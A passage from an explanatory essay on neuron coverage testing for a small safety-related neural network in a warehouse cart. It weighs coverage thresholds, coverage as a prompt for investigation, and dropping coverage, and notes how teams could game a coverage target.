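The team should check these explanations before relying on them. A neuron that responds to snow may also respond to white plastic wrapping, which is common indoors, so the team should also run some unusual indoor images for the 13 neurons in the second row. After deleting neurons, it should confirm that every test output stays the same. Deleting the seven unexplained neurons seems safer than keeping them, because there is no evidence either way about their behaviour, although one of them might have responded usefully to something rare.

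Examining each inactive neuron is practical for a small network. At half an hour per neuron, the 60 neurons take 30 hours. If 1% of the 262,144 neurons in the narrower count for Llama-2-7B were inactive, the same work would take about 1,300 hours, and the findings would be harder to interpret. For such a model, a team could examine a random sample of the inactive neurons or use a measure of input variety instead.

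### Threshold, prompt or neither

Requiring a minimum coverage score for release encourages teams to activate neurons in the easiest way, which rarely finds a hazard. Some people favor such a requirement because an auditor can check a number quickly and a team under pressure to deliver can't argue with it. Aviation has used such rules for code for decades. But if the cart's target were 99%, the team would need to activate only ten more neurons, and a few images of random noise might do it. The network would then pass without a single test of a wheelchair user. The team could also reach the target by lowering the activation threshold or deleting neurons.

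Others would drop coverage altogether. Bezzecchi and colleagues' remark that one test can give 100% coverage supports this view, as do the weak correlations between coverage and faults. Statistically, a neuron that stays inactive in 47,500 random encounters is probably active very rarely in use, and the overall failure limit already includes any errors it causes. The 30 hours might be better spent collecting more encounters.

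That argument is sound if the random sample represents future use, which is the assumption a safety team has most reason to doubt. The sample came from one warehouse over one period. If the training data is broader, the inactive neurons can point to conditions that everyone forgot. Comparing the two sets of images directly, for example with input distribution coverage, might reveal the same gaps with less effort. No experiment has yet shown which method finds more gaps.

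Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest using coverage only to prompt an investigation. This avoids the problems of a target, but a busy team can glance at the list of inactive neurons and move on. For a small network in a safety-related role, the best rule seems to be to require the team to record an explanation and an action for every inactive neuron before release, whatever the coverage score. An auditor can check that record almost as easily as a percentage, and noise images would not help the team fill it in.

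This work should come after the labelled tests for each hazard, and a team that can't do both should skip it. A team that tries it should count the missing conditions it finds. If it finds none over several projects, it has good reason to stop.
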